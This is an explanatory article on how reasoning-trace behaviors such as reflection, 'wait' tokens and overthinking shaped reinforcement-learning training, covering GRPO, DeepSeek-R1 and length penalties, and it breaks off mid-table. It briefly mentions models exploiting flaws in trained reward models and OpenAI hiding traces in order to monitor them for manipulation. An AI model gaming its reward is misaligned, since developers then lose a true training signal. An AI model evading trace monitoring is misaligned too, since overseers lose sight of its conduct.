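# How Behaviors Seen in Reasoning Traces Shaped Reinforcement-Learning Training

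## Reasoning traces and how reinforcement learning uses them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can range from a few lines to tens of thousands of words. Much of it reads like a person's scratch paper, with calculations, checks, the word "wait", and fresh starts. Since January 2025, developers have read these traces closely, named the habits they found, and changed how they train or run their models to encourage some habits and discourage others. To judge whether this works, readers need to know roughly how training turns text into a learning signal.

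### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. Common words are usually one token, while rare words are usually split into several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. In the first stage of training, developers feed the model trillions of tokens of existing text and adjust its weights, the numbers that define it, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but Wang, Ramnath and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) that continuing text is different from following an instruction.

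In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to predict those responses, with every token counting equally. The model can learn only what the examples contain. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, gives this as a reason to be wary of the method, because solutions written by people tend to skip the steps where the writer doubted and checked.

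Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers to imitate, only a question and a way to score responses. The model writes a complete response (a rollout) and receives a reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In DeepSeek's mathematics training, a program compared the answer with a reference and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming contests, it ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the data because it could not grade them reliably. A separate reward covered formatting, such as marking where the trace begins and ends, but neither reward depended on how the model reasoned.

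The alternative is a process reward, where a second trained model scores each step. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, the model being trained learns to exploit their flaws over long training runs.

### One number for the whole response

The algorithm DeepSeek used is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a half-finished response is going. GRPO does away with that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and scores each against the others:

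A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, A_i is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. For four rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If only one rollout is correct, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the correct rollout gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct rollout is therefore reinforced more strongly when success is rare in its group. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no learning signal. Real groups are larger, with 64 rollouts per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

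Training then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage. Further terms in the formula limit the size of each update and help keep the model close to a reference copy. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a correct rollout finds the answer in ten lines and then takes a page to confirm that 7 × 8 is 56, each token of that page gets +1, the same as the tokens in the line that solved the problem. If a wrong rollout has nine correct steps and one mistake, every token in it gets −1. As *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) notes, GRPO therefore makes useful derivations, repeated checks and abandoned branches in a rollout more or less probable together.

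Averaging over many rollouts partly corrects this. If a habit appears as often in wrong rollouts as in right ones, training encourages and discourages it about equally, and its frequency stays roughly the same. But training also reinforces habits that accompany success without causing it. If a model re-checks mostly when it already has the right answer, it will learn to re-check more often. So the growth of a behavior during training is, on its own, weak evidence that the behavior helps.

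Some methods assign credit more finely. VinePPO, which the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes, stops at a point inside the trace, has the model finish the solution several times from there, and records the share of continuations that earn the reward. A step that raises this share helped. This requires a batch of extra continuations for every point measured. Other methods, several of which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) collects, split the response into segments and give each its own advantage. Long traces also make it harder for PPO's second network to predict the final reward. DeepSeek observed that a model that revises itself may later contradict what it wrote early on, so a partial response is a poor guide to that reward.

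Reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful rollouts, as Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues stress in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). The behaviors a model already shows before reinforcement learning, even rarely, therefore matter a great deal. If a model never abandons a failing approach in any rollout, there are no backtracking tokens to make more probable. Making failed rollouts less probable frees up probability for other text, but nothing steers it toward backtracking.

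### Three places to intervene

Someone who notices a behavior in reasoning traces can respond by changing the training data, the reward, or the decoding method. DeepSeek changed both the data and the reward for its own model.

Before the main reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of example traces. It preferred traces that start by making sense of the problem and that include reflection and verification, and it had annotators and a language model rewrite them in a conversational first person. Such data changes which traces the model samples, and therefore which ones the reward can reinforce. It also makes behaviors in later traces harder to interpret, because they may come from the examples rather than from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek warned that the vivid reasoning style mostly reflects its own engineering and is not a sign of humanlike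 intelligence.

After DeepSeek saw traces that mixed English and Chinese, it added a reward term equal to the share of words in the target language. In a trial on a smaller model, the traces stayed in one language, mathematics scores held steady, and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek knowingly accepted some loss of performance to make the traces readable.

Decoding is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text at inference time, when the model is in use. During decoding, software can cut a trace short, or insert a word the model did not choose and let the model continue from there. Because the weights stay the same, this is the easiest way to test an idea, but the effect lasts only as long as the intervention.

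### Reading the traces

All of this depends on reading the traces correctly. Reading them by hand is the oldest method and still the best for finding things nobody was looking for. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that a small Qwen model, trained on a number puzzle, at first wrote comments on its attempts, for example that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later in training, it dropped the comments and just tried combinations until one worked. Hand reading is prone to selection bias, because a person can read only a few dozen traces out of millions, and the striking ones get remembered and published.

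Keywords can be counted in every trace with very little compute. DeepSeek asked three experts to suggest words that signal reflection and merged their suggestions into a list of ten, including "wait", "mistake", "check" and "but". Keyword counts can overstate reflection, because "but" appears in plenty of sentences that re-examine nothing. They can also understate it. The checking that the Qwen model did without announcing it would score zero, so checking would appear to decline when only the commentary had disappeared.

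A language model can also act as the classifier. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label their traces for behaviors such as verification and backtracking. A language model can recognize paraphrases that a word list would miss, but it typically errs by accepting text that only sounds right. For example, it may label "let me double-check" as verification when the trace then just restates the same line. Because this kind of error repeats across the whole data set, a larger sample does not remove it. Researchers should at least compare some of the labels with human judgments.

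Reading a trace, however carefully, only shows what the model wrote. The model's computation takes place in its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces for each token. Researchers can record these and, for instance, train a small classifier (a probe) to predict from them whether the model's current answer is correct. The probe's prediction may differ from what the trace suggests. A trace can contain a check that had no influence on the answer, and a model can detect an error without writing about it, but researchers can't tell from the text alone which has happened.

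### From STaR to o1

Training a model on its own successful reasoning predates the current wave by several years. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write a rationale for each question, kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on those, and repeated the process. They pointed out that this approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, since failed rationales are discarded and the model learns nothing from them. The method also credits each response as a whole, on the assumption that rationales ending in the correct answer are better. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, their 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

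The loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by showing the model the correct answer to a question it had gotten wrong, asking for a rationale that led to that answer, and then training on the rationale as if the model had written it without the hint. This was useful, but it was not designed to teach the model to recover from a mistake.

That was the aim of Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. Their task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example in which the player must make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. A search program first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but adding or subtracting the remaining 3 gives 13 or 7. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which with the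 5 gives 11 or 1. It then goes back and tries 2 + 3 = 5, which leads to the solution, 5 + 5 = 10. Stream of Search writes the whole search as one string, including the dead ends, and trains a model to predict it.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 such searches, only about 57% of which reached a solution. It solved 51.27% of new problems. An identical model trained only on the shortest correct solutions solved 25.73%, even though its training data contained far more correct answers. Some of that gap surely comes from the search model getting more tries, since a search counts as correct if the solution appears anywhere in it. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the search model solved 36% of the problems that the programs used to generate its data had failed to solve. These results cover only one puzzle in an artificial notation,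 and the model backtracked because the researchers had included backtracking in its training data.

Getting a general-purpose model to correct itself in ordinary language proved harder. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each problem in MATH, a set of competition questions. Accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because the model made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections hardly helped, with the best variant gaining 1.8 points between attempts. The fine-tuned models often did not change their first answer.

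Plain reinforcement learning on correctness risked the same collapse, since a model can earn its reward by answering well the first time and then changing nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. They first improved the second attempt while holding the first close to the original model's, then trained both attempts with a bonus for improving between them. The base model lost 11.2 points from its first attempt to its second, while the trained model gained a little over 4. That is a 15.6-point improvement over the base model, but the gain from a second attempt was still modest for such complex training.

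OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published the same month, introduced the model o1. OpenAI reported that through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to recognize and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and switch approaches when one was failing. Its accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent thinking per question.

The most prominent evidence came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. Each year has two exams of 15 problems. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it and a lucky guess is unlikely. The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct. Evaluators often estimate it by sampling many responses per problem and averaging; DeepSeek used 64. One problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points, so small gaps between models deserve little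 weight. OpenAI's post reported a much larger gap on the 2024 exams, where o1 scored 74.4% pass@1 and the earlier GPT-4o scored 9.3%.

OpenAI published a handful of sample traces and hid the rest from users, showing them summaries instead. Its reasons included competitive advantage and the hope of monitoring the hidden text for signs of manipulation. It argued that such monitoring works only if the trace is not trained for policy compliance or user preferences. The post did not explain how the training worked, so other laboratories had to work out for themselves how to reproduce the behaviors it listed and match its score.

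## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1-Zero begins to reflect without being taught

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a report on how it trained two models of its own. DeepSeek-R1, the finished product, went through several rounds of training, some of them on example traces. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the more radical experiment, DeepSeek rewarded a base model for correct answers without showing it any examples of reasoning. During training, the model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly re-evaluated what it had already written.

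### Training without examples

The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for any one token. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked examples before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the report published in *Nature* that September.

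The reward was a plain sum of two terms with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, so once every rollout in the group follows the format, the format term cancels out and only accuracy distinguishes them.

DeepSeek also wrapped each question in a short template that described an assistant thinking through the problem before answering and showed where each part should go. The model therefore didn't have to learn that writing out its reasoning helps. But the template didn't mention checking, reflection or any problem-solving strategy, because DeepSeek wanted to see which habits would develop without a hint.

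Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips and cost an estimated $202,000.

Such training works only if the base model is already right some of the time, because a group with no correct rollout provides no learning signal. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for Nature, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*. DeepSeek-V3-Base began with 15.6% pass@1 on AIME 2024. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, the chance of at least one correct rollout in 16 is 1 − 0.844^16, or about 93%, compared with about 15% if it solves the question 1% of the time. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, brought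 no meaningful gains on AIME. As their responses got longer, these models tended to repeat themselves and did not reason better.

The method worked with the large model. Guo and colleagues report that its AIME score was 77.9% by the end of training; the January preprint reported 71.0%. When DeepSeek sampled many responses to each problem and took the most common answer, the score reached 86.7%. The model also improved on MATH, whose problems come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

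Memorized answers could explain part of these scores, since the 2024 exams took place before the base model's training data ended in July of that year. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledged that paraphrases could remain. The best evidence against memorization is that the finished R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which was held after its training, compared with 79.8% on the 2024 AIME. The improvement in mathematics was therefore mostly real, though it is harder to tell whether reflection caused it.

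### Counting reflective words

DeepSeek's list of reflective words contained "wait", "mistake", "check", "but", "however", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong" and "evaluate". *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the course of training. The use of "wait" rose more abruptly. It was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

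The sevenfold rise is much less impressive given that responses grew far longer over the same period. DeepSeek's description of the count mentions no adjustment for length. If a 500-token response contains two words from the list and a later 5,000-token response contains twelve, the count has risen sixfold, but the rate has fallen from 4 per thousand tokens to 2.4. If DeepSeek counted words per response, the same increase could occur even if the model's text had become less reflective for its length.

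The total may still matter, because someone who checks their work six times in a long solution has done more checking than someone who checks once in a short one. But it can't show that training favored reflection over the other things the model was writing. To show that, DeepSeek would have needed the rate per thousand tokens, preferably with separate figures for correct and incorrect responses.

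### The "aha moment"

The best-known evidence is a single trace from partway through training. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1.

The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again, and arrives at

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0.

DeepSeek left out some of the text that follows, and the published excerpt resumes with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model then writes that it will go through the problem again step by step. It returns to the original equation, squares both sides, and gets √(a + x) = a − x². The excerpt ends as the model suggests squaring both sides again.

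Stopping to look again made sense because squaring an equation can introduce false solutions. With a = 3, the fourth-degree equation has four real solutions, but only x = 1 satisfies the original. Adding all four gives 0, which is the wrong answer. A useful check would discard the false solutions, and the form √(a + x) = a − x² helps because its right-hand side can't be negative.

The excerpt ends before the model finds any error or reaches a final answer, and the second attempt starts with the same algebra as the first. The fourth-degree equation follows correctly from the original, so no visible algebra mistake preceded the "wait" line. The example is good evidence that the model could interrupt itself and start over, but no evidence that doing so helped.

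The preprint described this trace as the model learning to allocate more thinking time by re-evaluating its first approach, and called the moment a testament to the model's growing reasoning abilities. DeepSeek later reduced the anthropomorphizing in response to peer reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the Nature version, Guo and colleagues characterize the aha moment by a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait", which readers can check. They kept the remark about the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning.

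Kambhampati told Science News that people had overly anthropomorphized the model's outputs. Because an outcome reward also reinforces dead ends, he thought it strange to train a model only on outcomes and then believe it had learned something about the process. His objection goes a little too far, because over many rollouts a habit that raises the chance of a correct answer will gain more reinforcement than one that doesn't.

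### The longer limit at step 8,200

The methods section of the Nature paper contains another possible explanation for the timing of the spike in "wait". DeepSeek capped each rollout at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the cap to 65,536. Guo and colleagues state that response length and performance both jumped as a result. The spike, which came after step 8,000, therefore roughly coincided with a change in training conditions. That change is also hard to reconcile with their claim, in the main text, that thinking time grew only through the model's own adaptation, without external modifications.

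The old length cap could have limited the use of "wait". A rollout that reaches the cap stops before giving its final answer, so it presumably earns no accuracy reward. If other rollouts in the group succeed, GRPO makes every token of the unfinished one less probable. Responses that repeatedly reconsider earlier steps are more likely than others to reach the cap, so the cap would indirectly penalize reflection. Once DeepSeek raised it, some of these responses could finish and earn a reward.

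The higher cap can't fully explain the model's use of "wait", which had already appeared thousands of steps earlier. Average responses ran to thousands of tokens rather than tens of thousands, so the old cap probably cut off only the longest ones. Plausibly, the model already used "wait" occasionally, and the higher cap let training reinforce it much more strongly. DeepSeek could test this with fairly little compute by taking the model from step 8,200 and training it for the remaining 2,200 steps under the old cap. If "wait" still spiked, the higher cap would not be the cause.

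The choice of algorithm may also have helped responses grow longer. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that PPO, as usually set up, subtracts a small penalty at every token for drifting away from the reference model. These penalties add up over a response, which may discourage long ones. GRPO handles the penalty separately from the reward, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which left the model freer to drift.

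### How untaught was it?

Nobody wrote examples of reflection for R1-Zero, but its base model had been trained on a large part of the web. By January 2025, the web included text generated by other AI models, possibly including reasoning traces. Some researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model would have taken in whatever AI-generated text was already online.

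To address this, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from August 2024, the month before OpenAI announced o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a model that has never seen o1-style traces. It also suggests that factors besides size matter, since DeepSeek's earlier attempt with a 7-billion-weight model had failed.

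These accuracy figures, however, don't show whether reflection was new to the model. People have been writing "wait, that's wrong" on the internet for decades, and researchers soon found reflective text in base models before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's evidence supports the narrower claim that a reward for correct answers was enough to make long, self-questioning traces common, without anyone choosing examples of them.

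### Making the traces readable

DeepSeek read R1-Zero's traces and found mixed languages and text that was hard to follow. The reward had done nothing to prevent either problem, so for R1 DeepSeek made one change to the reward and one to the training data.

The change to the reward was the language-consistency term, which DeepSeek simply added to the other two:

reward = accuracy + format + share of words in the target language

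A trace with 900 of its 1,000 words in the target language would get 0.9 from the new term, and GRPO's normalization can turn that small shortfall into a strong penalty. If four rollouts are all correct and well formatted, but three have a language score of 1 and one has 0.9, their mean is 0.975 and their standard deviation is about 0.043. The mixed trace then gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a wrong answer in a group with three correct ones. On questions that the model has already mastered, accuracy no longer provides a signal, so the language term can determine the advantage entirely.

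DeepSeek tested the term on a 7-billion-weight relative of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that language consistency gradually deteriorated without it. Coding scores dropped slightly with the term, which may have been because switching languages was sometimes useful to the model, or just because a second objective interfered with the first. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covered only one small model. But the term clearly worked as a fix for language switching, because the reward directly measures what the developers wanted to change.

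DeepSeek changed the data by adding a set of rewritten example traces, which it calls "cold-start" data. It sampled several traces per question from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of them. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, then rewrote more in the same way, translating mixed-language traces into the language of the question, and people checked the results.

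R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 uses "I" more often. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motivation for this change as "primarily product-driven", because users find a trace more engaging when it reads like a person thinking in the first person. DeepSeek acknowledged that this style could lead users to trust the model more than they should.

Guo and colleagues tested the model at each stage of the process. The table shows three of their benchmarks: AIME 2024, the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad (CNMO), and IF-Eval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions.

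| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, then reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on cold-start examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Dev3, then reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

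Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME, down from R1-Zero's 77.9%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the cold-start set. DeepSeek trained Dev1 from the original base model, which had scored 15.6%, rather than from R1-Zero. Measured from that baseline, a few thousand edited traces produced most of the gain that R1-Zero had made over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning.

The later stages recovered the loss on AIME, and R1 finished slightly ahead of R1-Zero. On CNMO, R1 still finished more than nine points behind, a gap Guo and colleagues report as statistically significant. R1-Zero also stayed ahead on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 75.8% to 71.5%. The human style may have hurt R1's performance, and DeepSeek allowed that R1-Zero's raw traces might have potential beyond what people would think to write. But the two models differ in other ways, including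 the cap on response length, which stayed at 32,768 tokens in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. R1 also became far better at following instructions and much easier to read, though it still reasoned too long on simple questions.

### Traces as teaching material

DeepSeek made Dev3 by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which were reasoning traces. It sampled the traces from Dev2, kept only those with correct answers, and threw out any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME, about the same as R1-Zero, before the final round of reinforcement learning.

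DeepSeek then used the same examples to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, a method called distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these models, yet *DeepSeek-R1* reports AIME scores of 28.9% for the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, and 72.6% for one with 32 billion. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen base model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached only 47.0%. For models of this size, imitating R1's traces worked better and took less computing power.

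The distilled models also picked up the reflective style. In one of the training examples that DeepSeek published, the task is to find the positive integer n for which a certain minimum sum is also an integer. The model that wrote the trace correctly reduces the sum to √(n⁴ + 289), says that this seems too simple, rechecks its steps, and finds no error. It then finds the answer, n = 12. The re-check changes nothing, but a model that learns to predict this text learns to write the re-check too. When a distilled model writes "wait", it may be following a pattern that helped a larger model solve problems, or copying one that never helped.

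DeepSeek concluded that the reasoning patterns discovered by larger models are crucial to improving smaller ones. The comparison with reinforcement learning supports the weaker claim that the traces as a whole are very good training data. Besides reflection, the traces contain correct mathematics, sensible choices of method and thousands of tokens of worked detail, and the smaller models were trained on all of it at once. Measuring what reflection contributes would require a second set of traces with the same mathematics but without the re-checks.

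## Early 2025: overthinking and penalties on total length

Before DeepSeek-R1 appeared, researchers had noticed that many reasoning traces continue long after the answer appears, which they called overthinking. Developers mostly responded by changing the reward so that longer responses scored lower. These penalties often shortened traces by a third or more with little loss of accuracy, but crude versions can also discourage correct answers to hard problems.

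### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, to add 2 and 3. The model reached 5 after 39 tokens, but its full response was 901 tokens long. It solved the problem 13 times, using methods such as counting objects, checking by subtraction, and converting the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals. GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies, so nearly half repeated an earlier strategy.

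To see how common this was, Chen and colleagues had another language model split responses into solutions, meaning stretches of text that each state an answer. QwQ averaged 3.5 solutions per problem on ASDIV, a set of elementary school problems, and 3.2 on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. R1, which the current version of the paper also covers, averaged 4.5 and 4.3. Within MATH500, QwQ wrote about 3.7 solutions per problem on the two easiest levels and 3.0 on the two hardest. Responses to hard problems were still longer overall because each solution took more tokens.

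Among the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct in more than 92%. Chen and colleagues therefore defined an efficiency score:

outcome efficiency = tokens up to the first correct answer / all tokens

They average this over problems and count a response with no correct answer as zero. The 2 + 3 response scores 39/901, or 4.3%. QwQ averaged 41.9% on ASDIV and 52.3% on MATH500.

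This score relies on hindsight, because it counts a check that confirms a correct answer as waste even though the model couldn't know the answer was correct, and even if the same habit catches errors elsewhere. Up to 8% of the correct responses reached the right answer only in a later solution. That share could account for as much as seven points of QwQ's 93.0% score on MATH500.

Chen and colleagues then tried removing the repeats. They sampled ten responses to each training problem, trimmed the correct ones, and trained QwQ to prefer a trimmed response to the longest one. When they kept only the text up to the first correct solution, average length on MATH500 fell from 2,408 tokens to 1,016, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. When they kept one more correct solution as a check, length fell to 1,331 tokens and accuracy was 92.8%. The two versions differ by nine problems out of 500, which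 is only weak evidence that one re-check is worth keeping. On AIME 2024, the version with the extra check used 46% fewer tokens than the original QwQ and got one fewer problem right.

### Rumination in R1

Because R1's traces were open, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) could study them closely in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. They read a sample by hand, identified the stages the traces shared, and had GPT-4o label 400 traces by stage. R1 typically restates the problem, works out a first answer, and then reconsiders it in a series of cycles before settling on a final one. Tasks differ mostly in the number and length of these later cycles. Some cycles try a new approach, while others re-examine a point that R1 has already checked, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination.

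In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and the task is to find the total. R1 reaches the correct answer, 3, then reconsiders three times what "half that much" might refer to, arriving at 3 each time.

Re-examination can also lead a model away from a correct answer. Another problem is to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and correctly gets 720. It then fixes one person's seat and gets 240, which counts only the arrangements with that person in the middle of the three. R1 goes back and forth between methods, and by the twentieth cycle it has produced a third answer, 480.

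Marjanović and colleagues used the share of five-word sequences that repeat within a trace as a rough measure of rumination. This share rose with problem difficulty, whereas Chen and colleagues found more repeated solutions on easy problems. The findings are compatible because a model can complete the whole solution to an easy problem several times, while on a hard one it may return to the same step without finishing.

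Marjanović and colleagues also sampled 50 traces for each AIME 2024 problem and sorted them by length. For several problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell, and the average over all problems followed the same pattern. In multiplication, R1 was always right on numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong beyond twelve. Between those sizes, accuracy again rose and then fell as traces got longer.

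Comparing traces for the same problem rules out the explanation that long traces belong to harder problems, but it doesn't show that length causes errors. A model that has taken a wrong turn may continue because it has not found an answer. Stopping it earlier would help only in cases like the seating problem, where R1 had already written the correct answer. Marjanović and colleagues consider both explanations but don't establish how common each is.

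Experiments that changed response length are more informative. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, R1 averaged 1,388 tokens without a limit. Marjanović and colleagues cut its traces off at various limits and made it answer from what it had written. They could nearly halve the number of tokens without a substantial loss of accuracy. In the opposite experiment, *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) added rewards and other incentives for longer responses. Responses got longer, but performance fell in all but one variant, and a smaller share of responses finished. Extra length is not valuable in itself, though GSM8K is too easy to show how much R1 needs on hard problems.

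### Five penalties

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published a length penalty in the same month as DeepSeek's report. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compare each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response receives λ, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise. The developers weight this term and add it to the correctness reward. Because the penalty slowed learning early on, they trained without it at first and switched it on later. They said they penalized length because responses grew during training, long responses were costly, and users disliked overthinking. They therefore started from the token count and did little analysis of what the extra tokens contained.

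Cost was also the motive for Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. They print a model's page-long answer to 1 + 1, but as an illustration rather than as the basis of the method. Their reward is

reward = correct × (1 − α × σ((length − mean) / std))

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and the mean and standard deviation cover only the correct responses to the same question. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Since α is below 1, even a very long correct response scores higher than a wrong one.

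Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, started from statistics on length and accuracy. They sampled 512 solutions to each of 64 MATH problems from two models and divided each problem's solutions into four groups by length. For Marco-o1, a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy fell steadily from 81.1% in the shortest group to 75.3% in the longest. They describe this as a consistent trend, but QwQ's accuracy was 44.9%, 49.9%, 45.9% and 45.3%, with the shortest group the worst by a small margin. Their reward compares each response with the average length and accuracy of the original model on the same problem:

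reward = (original length / length) − 1 + λ × (correct − original accuracy)

The λ here is a fixed weight, unrelated to Kimi's.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, wanted users to be able to choose how much computation a model spends. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2000 tokens" to each question and rewarded the model for complying:

reward = correct − α × |target − length|

They set α to 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. The formula penalizes responses for being too short as well as too long. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling:

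reward = correct × clip(α × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct response exactly at the ceiling earns 0.5, so a correct response slightly over it still earns more than a wrong one, and a correct response well under it earns more than 0.5.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses a narrower problem. The developers worried that counting every response cut off at the length cap as a failure penalizes sound reasoning. They replaced the sudden failure with a gradual deduction:

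- up to 16,384 tokens: 0
- from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens: (16,384 − length) / 4,096
- beyond 20,480 tokens: −1

*DAPO* gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts a penalty if the response is very long. A correct response of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. Thirteen re-checks of 2 + 3 would not be penalized, because the response would still be short. *DAPO* also reports gibberish and repeated words in very long responses, but uses this to justify a different change, to how the training loss weights tokens.

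### One group of rollouts

To see how such penalties change the training signal, suppose a model writes four responses to a question: A is correct and takes 2,000 tokens, B is correct and takes 6,000, C is wrong and takes 4,000, and D is wrong and takes 10,000. The table gives each response's reward, followed by its advantage under GRPO. Moonshot uses a different algorithm, but the penalties affect the ranking in the same way.

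The "Kimi" column uses a weight of 1. The "linear" column uses the simple penalty that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) treats as standard, in which a correct response gets a reward of 1 − γ × length and a wrong one gets 0. With γ at 0.0001, every 1,000 tokens lower a correct response's reward by 0.1. The last column applies the same linear penalty to a harder question on which every response takes twice as many tokens.

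| Response | No penalty | Kimi | Linear | Linear, lengths doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, 2,000 | 1 → +1.00 | 1.5 → +1.26 | 0.8 → +1.51 | 0.6 → +1.67 |
| B: correct, 6,000 | 1 → +1.00 | 1.0 → +0.63 | 0.4 → +0.30 | −0.2 → −1.00 |
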